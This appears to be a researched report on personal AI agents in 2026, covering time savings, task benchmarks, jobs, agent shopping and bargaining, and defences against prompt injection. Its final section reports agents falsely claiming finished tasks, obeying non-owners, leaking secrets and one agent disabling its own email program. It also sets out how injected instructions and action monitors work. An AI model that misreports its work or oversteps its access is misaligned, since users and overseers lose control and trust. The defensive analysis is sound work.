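*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) estimates how long tasks take with two Perplexity products: Search, which answers questions, and Computer, an agent that can write files, run programs and use other services. The researchers found 10,000 pairs of sessions in which the same person opened with nearly the same request in both products. They estimate that a task takes 269 minutes with Search and 36 with Computer, a saving of 87%.

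The researchers estimated the 269 minutes without timing anyone doing the work. They looked at what Computer did in each session, assigned each action the number of minutes a person would need, such as 15 to write a new file and 10 to edit one, and added these up. The 36 minutes are the 26 that Computer ran on average plus 10 that the researchers assumed the user would spend writing the request and reviewing the result.

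The method could exaggerate the saving, because an agent may not work as a person would. If Computer edits a file six times to fix its own mistakes, the method counts an hour of human work that a careful person might not have needed. The researchers calculate that Computer would still be faster on average if their estimates of human time were several times too high, or if oversight took hours. A language model given only the requests estimated the human time at 227 minutes, which lends the researchers' estimates some support, though this figure is also a guess.

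PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* points out that three of the study's four authors work for Perplexity, and that they tested no competing product. The choice of tasks is a bigger problem for judging personal agents. Only 7.9% of the Computer sessions used a connection to an outside service, so the study is mainly about research and documents and provides little evidence about tasks such as rebooking a flight.

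The paper's model helps explain why small errands may not be worth delegating. An agent takes longer to brief and check than a chatbot but saves time on every step, so it pays when:

number of steps > extra minutes for briefing and checking ÷ minutes saved per step

By the study's estimates, a step takes 2.66 minutes with Search and 0.46 with Computer, a saving of 2.2 minutes. If briefing and checking the agent take 10 extra minutes, it saves time only on tasks with at least five steps, or at least 14 steps if they take 30 minutes.

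The journalist Casey Newton's trial of dots was one of the better cases. His dot turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule, answered a bookkeeper's questions and found the lease and budget figures for an insurance form. He estimated that it did two hours of work for 15 minutes of his effort, Newsroom America reported. That figure is one person's guess after limited testing. Dots had problems on stage during OpenAI's launch demonstration, The American Bazaar reported in *OpenAI’s new AI agent has a ‘slow morning’* (2026).

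### How often agents finish office tasks

In tests published between January and August 2026, agents often failed to finish long tasks. *OS-Marathon* (2026) gave them repetitive office work such as filing an expense report with many receipts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the best performer, completed 16.2% of the lighter tasks and 6.8% of the harder ones. Some agents apparently treated a message accepting one invoice as a sign that the whole report was done.

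*CAP* (2026) tested agents on tasks that spanned several websites. Comet fully completed only 6% of the tasks, but it got through 48% of the work on average, more than any other agent. An answer had to meet every item on a checklist to count as a success, and people also failed some of the tasks.

Tasks that are easy for people aren't always easy for agents. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), two annotators timed each computer task to estimate how long a skilled user would need. Agents had serious difficulty with 76% of the tasks that would take a person over two hours, but also with 44% of those that would take under 30 minutes. According to the paper, this is because even a short task can require an agent to read a crowded screen and click in exactly the right place.

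AI models also struggle with document work. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested them on 200 tasks from a certification exam in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Claude Opus 4.7 scored best among models that had to write all their code in one attempt, with 36.6% against a reference threshold of 60. Autonomous coding agents given the same tasks could write code that ran, but they still struggled to carry out the right operations in the Office programs.

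All these scores predate dots, which run on the newer GPT-6 Astra, so current products probably do considerably better. Test designers have also begun to measure smaller jobs separately. *OfficePrism* (2026), published in November, has 420 tasks, each within one business function, such as finding a department's head and switching on that person's out-of-office message. Other recent tests, which *EvoCowork* (2026) surveys, judge the finished spreadsheet or presentation.

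### Briefing, checking and repairing

A half-finished task can leave the user with more work than one the agent never started. In one OS-Marathon test, an agent had to fill in an insurance form using five supporting files. It added only two of them before emailing the form. A real user would have had to notice the mistake, write to the insurer and send the form again.

Such failures reduce the time an agent saves. Suppose a user has ten errands that take 20 minutes each by hand, or 200 minutes in all. With an agent, the user spends 3 minutes briefing it on each errand and 4 minutes checking the result. Each failure adds another 40 minutes, because the user has to undo the damage and then do the errand by hand.

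| Failures in ten errands | User's time with the agent | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 minutes | 130 minutes |
| 1 | 110 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 2 | 150 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 3 | 190 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 4 | 230 minutes | None, and 30 minutes lost |

An agent that succeeds 60% of the time can be worse than no agent, even if it is free. Users could reduce the loss by learning which errands it handles well, but agents are inconsistent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent may succeed at a task once and fail when it repeats the same task, so one success is a poor reason to stop checking its work. The paper suggests that agents should ask when an instruction is unclear, which would prevent some failures but take up more of the user's attention.

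Computer already asks users for input fairly often, stopping for approval in 24.2% of the matched sessions and asking an open question in 16.9%. Users also typed more, with a median of 652 characters, about 46% above the 448 they typed with Search. When they wrote back after Computer's first answer, about a quarter of their messages asked it to revise or verify something. The share was nearly the same for Search, so people were still checking the agent's work. Computer did seem to satisfy them more often, since 10.8% of its answers led to some sign of displeasure, compared with 16.6% for Search.

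Users may get faster with practice. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that experienced users of Claude were more likely to get successful responses. Learning probably explains some of the difference, but people who got poor results early on may also have stopped using Claude before they became experienced.

Agents can also be slow. *OSExpert* (2026) found that computer-use agents took 5 to 50 times as long as human experts on complex tasks. The delay matters little if the user is asleep or doing something else, but it could matter a lot if the task is urgent, such as booking the last seat on a flight.

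In software development, where agents have been in use longest, faster work seems to translate only partly into finished products. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* cites a study of more than 100,000 developers in which autonomous coding agents raised coding activity by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and software releases by 30%. People still had to review and combine the code.

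### The cost to people who receive the messages

An agent that saves its user time can create extra work for other people. Suppose an agent asks 20 plumbers for a quote instead of the three its user would have phoned, and saves the user an hour. If the 17 extra plumbers each spend 10 minutes on a reply and none of them gets the job, they lose almost three hours between them.

Completing job applications made up 2.3% of Comet users' agent requests, about four times the share for sending email, and another 1.1% involved messages or connection requests to professional contacts. Some of these applications are probably among the extra ones that Shahidi and colleagues expect to burden employers.

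In the Copilot trial, workers answered about as many email conversations as before, but they had to send each message themselves, which limits how many they will send. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report, found that workers with Copilot created slightly more Word documents and read their colleagues' documents a little more often.

Agents can greatly increase the amount of text a worker produces. Johnston and colleagues report that the median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. Much of that may be working material that nobody else sees, but any part that reaches a colleague takes time to read. If the colleague has an agent summarise it, somebody still has to check the summary.

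### Secretaries, bookkeepers and travel agents

Secretaries and executive assistants sort email and arrange meetings, bookkeepers reconcile spending, and travel agents compare flights. People now give all of these tasks to AI agents, but losing several tasks does not necessarily eliminate a job.

Suppose ten executive assistants each spend 30% of their week on scheduling and travel booking, and agents take over two-thirds of that work. That frees a fifth of the assistants' time, or the equivalent of two full-time jobs. The employer could dismiss two assistants, leave the next two vacancies unfilled, assign each assistant to more managers or give them work that nobody had time for. Records of what people ask an agent to do can't show which of these happened.

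*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* describes a 2026 model by Garicano and colleagues in which jobs whose tasks are easy to separate face more pressure from automation. A bookkeeper who mainly enters invoices would fit that description. An executive assistant might be safer if arranging the calendar depends on knowing which meetings the manager would drop.

Agents may also let people do work that they would once have passed to a specialist. People worked outside their own occupation more often when using Computer than the same people did when using Search, by an average of 9 percentage points. A manager who produces her own expense analysis may need less of a bookkeeper's time, or she may be doing an analysis that nobody would otherwise have done.

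The evidence on employment so far covers AI in general and does not isolate the effect of agents that act in a user's accounts. Dillon and colleagues cite research by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found that the widespread use of chatbots at work in Denmark had no measurable effect on earnings or hours. Johnston and colleagues cite a 2026 study of job advertisements by Chen and colleagues, which found lower demand in jobs that AI could automate and higher demand in jobs where people work alongside it. Both findings can be true, because employers may advertise fewer jobs long before they change the pay or hours of existing employees.

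Official figures can't yet isolate the effect of personal agents on jobs. When the Perplexity researchers used the annual US survey of jobs and wages by occupation in June 2026, its latest data were from May 2025. Muse and dots launched in September 2026, so even a survey from May 2026 would be too early to show their effect.

Later figures will also be hard to interpret. Secretaries lost much of their typing to word processors and email decades ago, and travel agents lost much of their trade to booking websites, so a further fall in either job's numbers might only continue an old trend. Employers also use chatbots, accounting software and their own company-wide agents, any of which could reduce the need for bookkeepers even without personal agents.

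Much of what personal agents do was never paid work. When a family that has never used a travel agent has an AI agent plan its holiday, the family saves an evening, which doesn't appear in employment statistics.

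## Whether agents buy and bargain well, and how markets respond

An agent can save a family an evening of holiday planning and still book a poor hotel or pay too much for it. Most of the evidence on how well agents buy comes from simulated markets, where researchers know which purchase would have been best.

### Choosing among many sellers

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market in which agents represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. The businesses were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer's agent had to find the lowest-priced business that offered particular items and amenities, such as flautas and live music. The agent could search, send messages, receive offers and pay.

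The researchers scored each purchase as follows:

benefit to the customer = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. The value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, its value is $40, so a customer who pays $18 and gets everything they asked for gains $22. A customer who asked for live music and pays $18 at a restaurant without it loses $18, even if the food is good.

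When the search tool gave agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total. Agents did worse with an ordinary keyword search, but the leading commercial models still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes, regardless of amenities.

Agents in this market made worse purchases when they had more options, although optimists expect agents to help people by comparing far more sellers than a person would. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

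Agents also accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third. This is harmless when the offers are equally good, but if many agents do this, a restaurant gains more by replying quickly than by cutting its prices.

Some businesses in the experiment invented awards and reviews or claimed that rivals' food was unsafe. These claims had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and little effect on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much easier to mislead.

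The businesses and customers were invented, and neither side learned from earlier deals, so a restaurant that lied didn't lose its reputation. The researchers also measured the agents against fixed rules rather than against people shopping in the same market.

### What sways an agent's choice

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop and randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels, so they could tell which changes caused an agent to choose differently. Each of three models made nearly 4,000 choices.

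The table shows the estimated effect on a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The last row applies the study's price estimates to a 10% price increase.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop labels it "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Its rating rises by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| The shop labels it "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
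| Its price rises by 10% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

The agents preferred cheaper and better-rated products and discounted advertising, but the shop's endorsement strongly influenced them. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label multiplied a product's odds of selection by about 2.9, while doubling the price divided them by about 3.1. A seller with the label could therefore charge almost twice as much without losing sales. The researchers had assigned the labels at random, so an agent that paid more for a labelled product got nothing for the extra money.

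A product's position on the page also affected the agents' choices. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling of its price, but for Gemini it offset an increase of only about 17%. Telling the agents to ignore position barely helped, and the bias remained when they read a plain text list instead of a web page. Telling them to prioritise price did make them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, so users can correct some of these habits with a simple instruction.

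Bansal and colleagues found much less position bias. When they listed three identical businesses, the leading models chose each about equally often. Their list was shorter and they tested some different models, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Allouah and colleagues didn't run the same test on people, who also favour top results and endorsed products, so their study doesn't show that agents shop worse than people. The agents' sensitivity to price was broadly similar to published estimates for human shoppers.

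The models in both experiments date from 2025, and later research updates the results only in part. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026) still used older models. It found that a better position was worth at most 3.2% of the price of headphones for models whose choices depended strongly on price, 14% for GPT-4o mini and over 80% for two models whose choices barely depended on price. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested newer models, but on searching for information rather than shopping. It measured confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The effect was 42 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the researchers detected none for Claude Opus 5. Newer models still differ widely, so a shopper can't assume that a recent one is free of bias.

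### How sellers respond

Sellers can learn what makes agents choose a product and change their pages accordingly. Allouah and colleagues tested this by asking a second AI model to rewrite the description of one of eight products without inventing any features. They ran 200 trials before the change and 200 after. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model. In three-quarters of cases the rewrite made no clear difference, but one phone cover gained 23.6 points.

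The rewrite didn't change the product, so a gain like this helps the buyer only if the new description is more informative. The experiment changed one seller's page at a time, and many of the gains might cancel out if every seller rewrote its page.

Sellers can also change their prices and terms. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car rental market in which language models played 200 renters, their assistants and six sellers. The sellers charged about $70 a day, below their costs, and made up the difference with two fees. These were a refuelling charge of up to $15, which only the renter could avoid, by filling the tank, and an add-on of up to $12 that the renter had to cancel online before a deadline.

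Simulated renters without an assistant cancelled the add-on in time on 36% of rentals. The rate was 97% with an assistant that could cancel it for them and 93% with one that only gave advice and reminders. This suggests that users can sometimes get most of the benefit without giving an agent the power to act. Real people might follow advice less faithfully, though. The simulated renters read the small print on 83% of days, while in field studies, at most 1% of shoppers opened a licence agreement.

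Across 30 simulated car rental markets, assistants that could act saved their users $13.70 a day when sellers didn't react. When sellers could react, they raised the daily rate and cut the fees, and the saving fell to $8.70. Of that $8.70, $3.70 came from renters who would otherwise have failed to book a car and paid for taxis, and sellers had little way to take back that part.

In economic theory, people without assistants may end up paying for other people's savings, because sellers may raise the basic price for everyone if half the customers avoid a fee. Huang and Xiao first ran a simpler model, which predicted that renters without an assistant would pay $3.60 more a day. In the full simulation, sellers reduced the fees for everyone, so these renters' spending rose by only about $0.40, too little to distinguish from no change.

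That result depended on how the simulated sellers set their fees and changed when other models played the sellers, so it is a poor forecast for any real market. Sellers could also obstruct agents. When a seller accepted cancellations only by phone, the success rate with an assistant fell to 13%.

### Many agents with the same favourite

Agents that share a model may also favour the same products. In the mock shop, agents often concentrated on a few products and ignored others entirely. Their choices could change sharply when an AI company updated its model. A small manufacturer might therefore lose much of its sales through agents overnight, even though its product, its price and its customers' needs had not changed.

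Similar choices cause a different problem when capacity is limited. If every agent in a city picks the same restaurant for Friday at eight, most users won't get a table while other good restaurants stay half empty.

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents in groups of nine chose between two options. A group could complete all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose the first option and at least two chose the second. In some groups, every agent saw the same random number, while in others each agent saw a different one. For one model, the different numbers barely changed how often agents chose the first option overall, but they produced more mixed groups, and nine of the 24 groups completed every job. A little randomness may therefore help agents spread out, though a user who wants the best restaurant might object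 if an agent picks another one for variety.

If everyone buys the same product, people also learn less about the alternatives. *The Evolution of Digital Search* (2026) warns that recommendations that seem good can make people less interested in exploring, which leaves the market with worse information. Agents might also help with this problem. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) points out that they can make it easier to collect and summarise customers' experiences, so a good caterer with few clients might become known sooner.

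### Stronger agents get better prices

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had agents trade real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then bargained with one another on Slack for a week without asking anyone for approval. One agent bought an employee the same model of snowboard he already owned. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each, and the employees exchanged the goods.

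Everyone in that market had the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. To compare models, Anthropic ran three more markets at the same time, and nobody carried out the deals made in them. In two of those markets, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. The evidence on unequal agents therefore comes from simulated sales of real items.

Opus got better terms than Haiku as both seller and buyer. On average, it sold the same item for $2.68 more and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference was more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. According to the report, Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers $24.18 on average, while Opus buyers paid them $18.63. That gap is larger, but the two averages cover different items, so the smaller estimates are a better guide.

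It is less certain whether people noticed. Of the 28 people surveyed afterwards who had used Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. They also rated deals by the two models as equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair. The survey was too small to rule out that some of them noticed a difference. However, they saw their results from all four markets side by side, and a real user would see only one, so a weak agent would probably be even harder to spot in practice.

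Different instructions didn't make up for a weaker model. Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no clear effect on what they paid or, after adjusting for their higher asking prices, on what they earned.

The employees were volunteers trading cheap items with colleagues, so the result may not hold against a company whose agent aims to maximise profit. If a better agent saved 12% on every negotiable purchase, a person who spent $3,000 a year on such purchases would save $360, more than the $240 a year that a $20 monthly subscription costs. Someone who spent $500 would save only $60, less than the subscription costs.

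The advantage of a stronger agent also shrinks when both sides have one. Anthropic estimates that replacing Haiku with Opus for both buyer and seller would change the price by only about 23 cents. People might then have to pay for a strong agent just to avoid getting worse deals when bargaining against other people's agents.

### When each person sends an agent

Agents working for different people also have to share things, such as a group booking or a clinic's calendar. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving everyone with a team with one agent per person. The comparison used up to five recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, in 77 scenarios where users' requests competed.

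Even when the agents could message one another, the teams did worse. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings:

| What the users shared | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for running AI models | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A deadline for software fixes | Value of completed fixes, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
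| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

The remaining setting was closest to everyday use of personal agents. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 people ordered food or booked a restaurant or trip together, and one person made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

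The team's messages often arrived too late. In nearly every case, a team member had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent could see it at checkout only 47% to 67% of the time. Agents also overrode one another. In 65% to 77% of the team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that contradicted the request, such as removing the item.

Better rules fixed part of the problem. When the researchers reran the orders that Opus 5 teams had got wrong, the teams honoured the request 46% of the time without any changes, and 73% of the time when checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above that of the single agent without those instructions.

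The study doesn't show that people should give up their own agents. The researchers designed the scenarios to create conflicts, and the single agent had the advantage of seeing everyone's requests together. An agent that serves a group also can't put one person's interests first, which supporters of a duty of loyalty want agents to do. That may not matter for a group dinner, but people splitting a large bill may prefer an agent that represents only them.

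### What agents bought in 2026

Real purchases by agents grew quickly in late 2026 but remained rare. In June, an executive at the payments company Adyen said that agent purchases across the industry were barely above zero, according to PYMNTS's *Adyen on Agentic Commerce* (2026). Adyen's rival Stripe later reported that the value of agent purchases it handled had reached 115 times its September 1 level, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026). Part of that increase came from one popular new product, Meta's Muse, which pays through Stripe's Link and launched a week after September 1.

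These purchases peaked over the four-day Black Friday weekend at an annual rate of more than $1 billion, or about $2.7 million a day. Adyen (2026) reports processing $49 billion for all shoppers over the same weekend, or about $12 billion a day.

Agents placed about one Black Friday order in 6,150, according to Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*. A further hundredfold increase would still leave them with less than 2% of orders. Much larger figures usually measure something other than orders placed by agents. Manic reports that more than half of shoppers used AI to help them choose, and The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) found that one in five began their shopping that week with AI. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week*, reports that visits by shopping agents to stores on one software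 platform quadrupled in a month. As with the early users of Perplexity's Comet browser, people seem to let agents browse much more often than they let them pay.

Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) gives the most detail on completed orders. Forter sells fraud prevention to online shops, and its figures cover only the shops in its network. It counted 197 times as many agent orders between November 26 and 30 as in the 2025 peak season, but doesn't say what share of all orders came from agents.

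| Agent | Share of agent orders, November 23–29 | Average order, September–November | Where it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | 53% | $229 | The shop's own pages |
| Grok (xAI) | 19% | $283 | The shop's own pages |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 18% | $238 | A checkout built for agents |
| Instinct | 6% | $230 | The shop's own pages |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | 2% | $235 | The shop's own pages |
| Google | 2% | $116 | A checkout built for agents |

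Agents' orders over the holiday season averaged $218, compared with $98 for purchases that people made directly. People use agents for different kinds of purchases, so the gap doesn't show that agents overspend. Travel orders by agents averaged $509, and travel made up more than 40% of agent spending on Stripe in early and mid-November. On Black Friday, retail made up 63% of that spending.

In the week of September 7, about 85% of agent orders on Forter's network went through special checkouts that shops provide for agents, using payment protocols from OpenAI and Google. By late November, the share had fallen to 20%. Total agent orders grew about sixteenfold over roughly the same period, which implies that orders through these checkouts nearly quadrupled. But orders through shops' ordinary pages grew far faster, because agents such as Muse can use those pages without waiting for the shop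 to adopt a protocol.

This gives shops less control over the terms than a special checkout does, because a shop that offers one has at least agreed to deal with agents. Forter advises shops not to copy Amazon in blocking all automated browsers, because doing so would turn away paying customers.

Agents have completed so few orders that most shops have little reason yet to redesign their pages for them. But shops already have a reason to try to get AI to recommend their products, since so many shoppers ask it for advice before buying the goods themselves.

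## How well safeguards stop hostile instructions

An attacker can use prompt injection, which means placing instructions in a web page or email, to make an agent do something its user never asked for. No known defence stops this every time, so agent providers combine several, an approach that OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* calls "defense in depth". Most of these defences also make the agent a little less useful.

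### Training, filters and a second model

Developers train models on examples of planted instructions and reward them for sticking to the user's task. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 also improved.

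A model trained to ignore every request in an email would ignore some that the user wants it to act on, such as the client's request in the Chicago example to meet on Friday instead of Thursday. A very suspicious model might keep stopping to ask the user about requests like this, while a more trusting one might also act on a stranger's requests.

A filter is a separate program that scans emails and web pages for hostile instructions before the agent reads them. Its main drawback is false alarms. Suppose a user gets 1,000 emails a month and one of them is an attack. A filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest emails would flag about 11 messages a month, 10 of them harmless. If the agent skips whatever the filter flags, the user might miss an airline's notice of a cancelled flight.

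A second model can instead check each action before the agent takes it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this in its optional "auto mode". The checking model receives the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the files and web pages the agent has read, so hostile text in them can't reach it directly. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and let through 17% of a small set of real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. None of those actions resulted from an attack, but a check on actions has to catch both overreach and attacks.

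Every check also takes time and computing power. OpenAI accepts this for the OpenClaw-like agents it runs internally, combining automatic review with monitoring, isolated computers and a separate identity for each agent.

Defences that pass a fixed set of tests have often failed against attackers who adapt to them, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

### Isolated computers and hidden credentials

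Some safeguards limit the damage after an attack has fooled the model. For example, an agent that runs on an isolated computer can't reach the files on the user's laptop. When OpenClaw is installed on a personal computer, it can by default use all the files, credentials and services there. If it runs on a separate machine, the user can choose what to share, but has to upload or connect everything the agent needs.

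Meta divides each Muse user's virtual machine into two parts, one for the agent and one for the security services and more sensitive data. According to Sheasha, even full administrator powers in its own part don't give the agent control of the whole machine. Everything the agent sends out or brings in passes through a checkpoint called Sentinel, which the agent can't override.

Running an agent on an isolated computer doesn't protect the user's connected accounts. If the agent has permission to send email, isolation won't stop it from sending a message to the wrong person, because the message leaves through a legitimate connection. The app that controls the agent can also have security flaws. Columbus (2026) reports in *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that Meta took less than a day to fix a flaw in Muse's Mac app that let malicious software already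 on the computer hijack the agent's access.

Hiding credentials from the model is little trouble for users, but it works only if they sign in the intended way. OpenAI warns that the protection doesn't cover passwords users paste into a chat with a dot or leave in a document.

Another option is to close the routes by which data could leave. ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode does this to make data theft by prompt injection harder (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls*). Turning it on disables some of ChatGPT's live web features, which help make an agent useful.

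### Planning before reading

A more ambitious approach is to decide what the agent will do before it reads anything a stranger could have written. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out instructions step by step.

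Suppose the Chicago client is named Ana, and the user asks the agent to send her the itinerary at the address in her latest email. CaMeL would handle the task like this:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the list of available tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that finds Ana's latest email, extracts an address, opens the itinerary and sends it to that address.
2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches the email without showing it to the planning model.
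3. A second model reads the email and returns the address. This model has no tools, so it can't send or open anything.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may see it. The address came from an email, and so far only the user may see the itinerary.
5. Before sending, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. If the policy says that private files may go only to people the user has approved, the interpreter stops and asks the user to confirm the address.

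If Ana's email also contained a hidden request for the user's bank statements, the request would fail because the program has no step that opens them and the model reading the email can't add one. The text might still trick that model into returning a stranger's address. The last step is meant to catch this, using labels that build on the same idea as Hardy's capabilities.

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add actions to the program, and that private data can't go to anyone the policy forbids. The interpreter enforces this, so it holds even if an attacker completely fools the model that reads the email. But the interpreter has to be free of serious errors, and somebody has to write a sensible policy. CaMeL also can't stop a hostile email from producing a false summary, which might lead the user to make a bad decision.

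Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving email, calendars, banking, travel and workplace chat. An agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with the security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL also typically used almost three times as many tokens, which makes each task more expensive.

The loss would probably be greater for many of the errands people give to agents. CaMeL works well when the planning model can work out the necessary steps from the user's request. If the user says "do whatever Ana asks in her email", the steps would have to come from the email, which would give its writer control over the agent. Rebooking a flight on an airline's website is similarly difficult because the right button to click depends on a page that the planning model isn't allowed to read.

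### How often attacks succeed

An attack success rate means little unless you know what the attackers targeted and how many attempts they had. Anthropic gave both for Claude Opus 4.6 in its February 2026 system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. It tested the model in two agents, one that operates a computer through the screen and one that writes code.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the other large set of measurements, from a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 leading models. They had to make an agent do something harmful without any sign of it in the agent's reply to the user.

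| What people attacked | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 using a computer screen, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| The same agent | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same agent with extra safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 writing code, no extra safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| 13 models using tools, writing code or operating a computer | 272,000 in total | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |

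The same model was very vulnerable in one setting and resisted every attack in another. A personal agent that browses shops and airlines is more like the screen-based agent than the coding agent, so a good result for a coding agent is weak evidence that a personal agent is safe. The competition's percentages are also lower partly because they count single attempts, while the 200-attempt figures measure how often at least one of 200 attempts succeeded.

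The attackers in the competition succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. Some of their methods worked on several model families. More capable models weren't consistently safer, so buyers can't assume that a more capable agent will be harder to fool.

These tests used models that companies have since replaced. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the document. But it also says the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon isn't immune either. PromptArmor, a security company, reports a successful attack on it in its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, and says it knows of no other benchmark in which one has worked. PromptArmor sells protection, so it has an interest in finding such attacks.

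Because attackers can keep trying, even a success rate of 1% per attempt can be too high. If attempts were independent, the chance of getting through at least once would be about 63% in 100 attempts and 95% in 300.

The tests of the screen-based agent show that such a calculation is only rough. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 20 attempts would have had a 98% chance of at least one success, but 200 real attempts reached only 78.6%. Some tasks seem to resist nearly every attack while others fail quickly, so the calculation overstates the danger for well-protected tasks and understates it for weak ones.

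An attacker can also try many people once each. If 1% of attempts succeed, sending one hostile email to each of a million users would compromise about 10,000 agents. At 0.1%, it would still compromise about 1,000.

### What researchers found in working agents

Success rates come from tests with a clear goal, such as getting an agent to leak a file. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) looked for less predictable failures. They gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts, file storage and the ability to run programs on their own virtual machines. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes normally and sometimes as attackers.

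The resulting paper describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and were vulnerable to people posing as their owners. Some passed unsafe practices on to other agents, and one system was partially taken over. One agent trying to protect a secret had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its own email program without properly checking that the secret was gone.

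In several cases, agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished, so an agent's own account of its work is a poor safeguard. A user who wants to confirm that an agent has deleted a confidential message needs to check the mailbox or a record made by ordinary software.

The agents also resisted some attacks, including requests to help forge emails and some attempts to manipulate them. Shapira and colleagues selected cases to illustrate problems and didn't measure how often they occurred, so the study doesn't give a failure rate for personal agents. Unlike many consumer products, the agents had no restrictions on how they used their tools.

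Still, the study found that someone who isn't the owner can ask the agent for information directly, without hiding anything in a web page. Filters may miss such a request because it may look ordinary. The agent therefore needs a reliable way to know who is asking and what that person may see, and a display name in a chat doesn't establish either.

### The safeguards in dots and Muse

OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse combine most of these defences. The descriptions come from the companies themselves, in Muse's case as of its launch.

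| Safeguard | Dots | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A separate cloud computer for each dot | A virtual machine for each user, with the agent confined to one part |
| Passwords | Hidden from the model when the user signs in through 1Password or OpenAI's form | Stored where the agent can't read them |
| Checks on the agent | A separate check before it acts | Sentinel, plus separate models that look for prompt injection |
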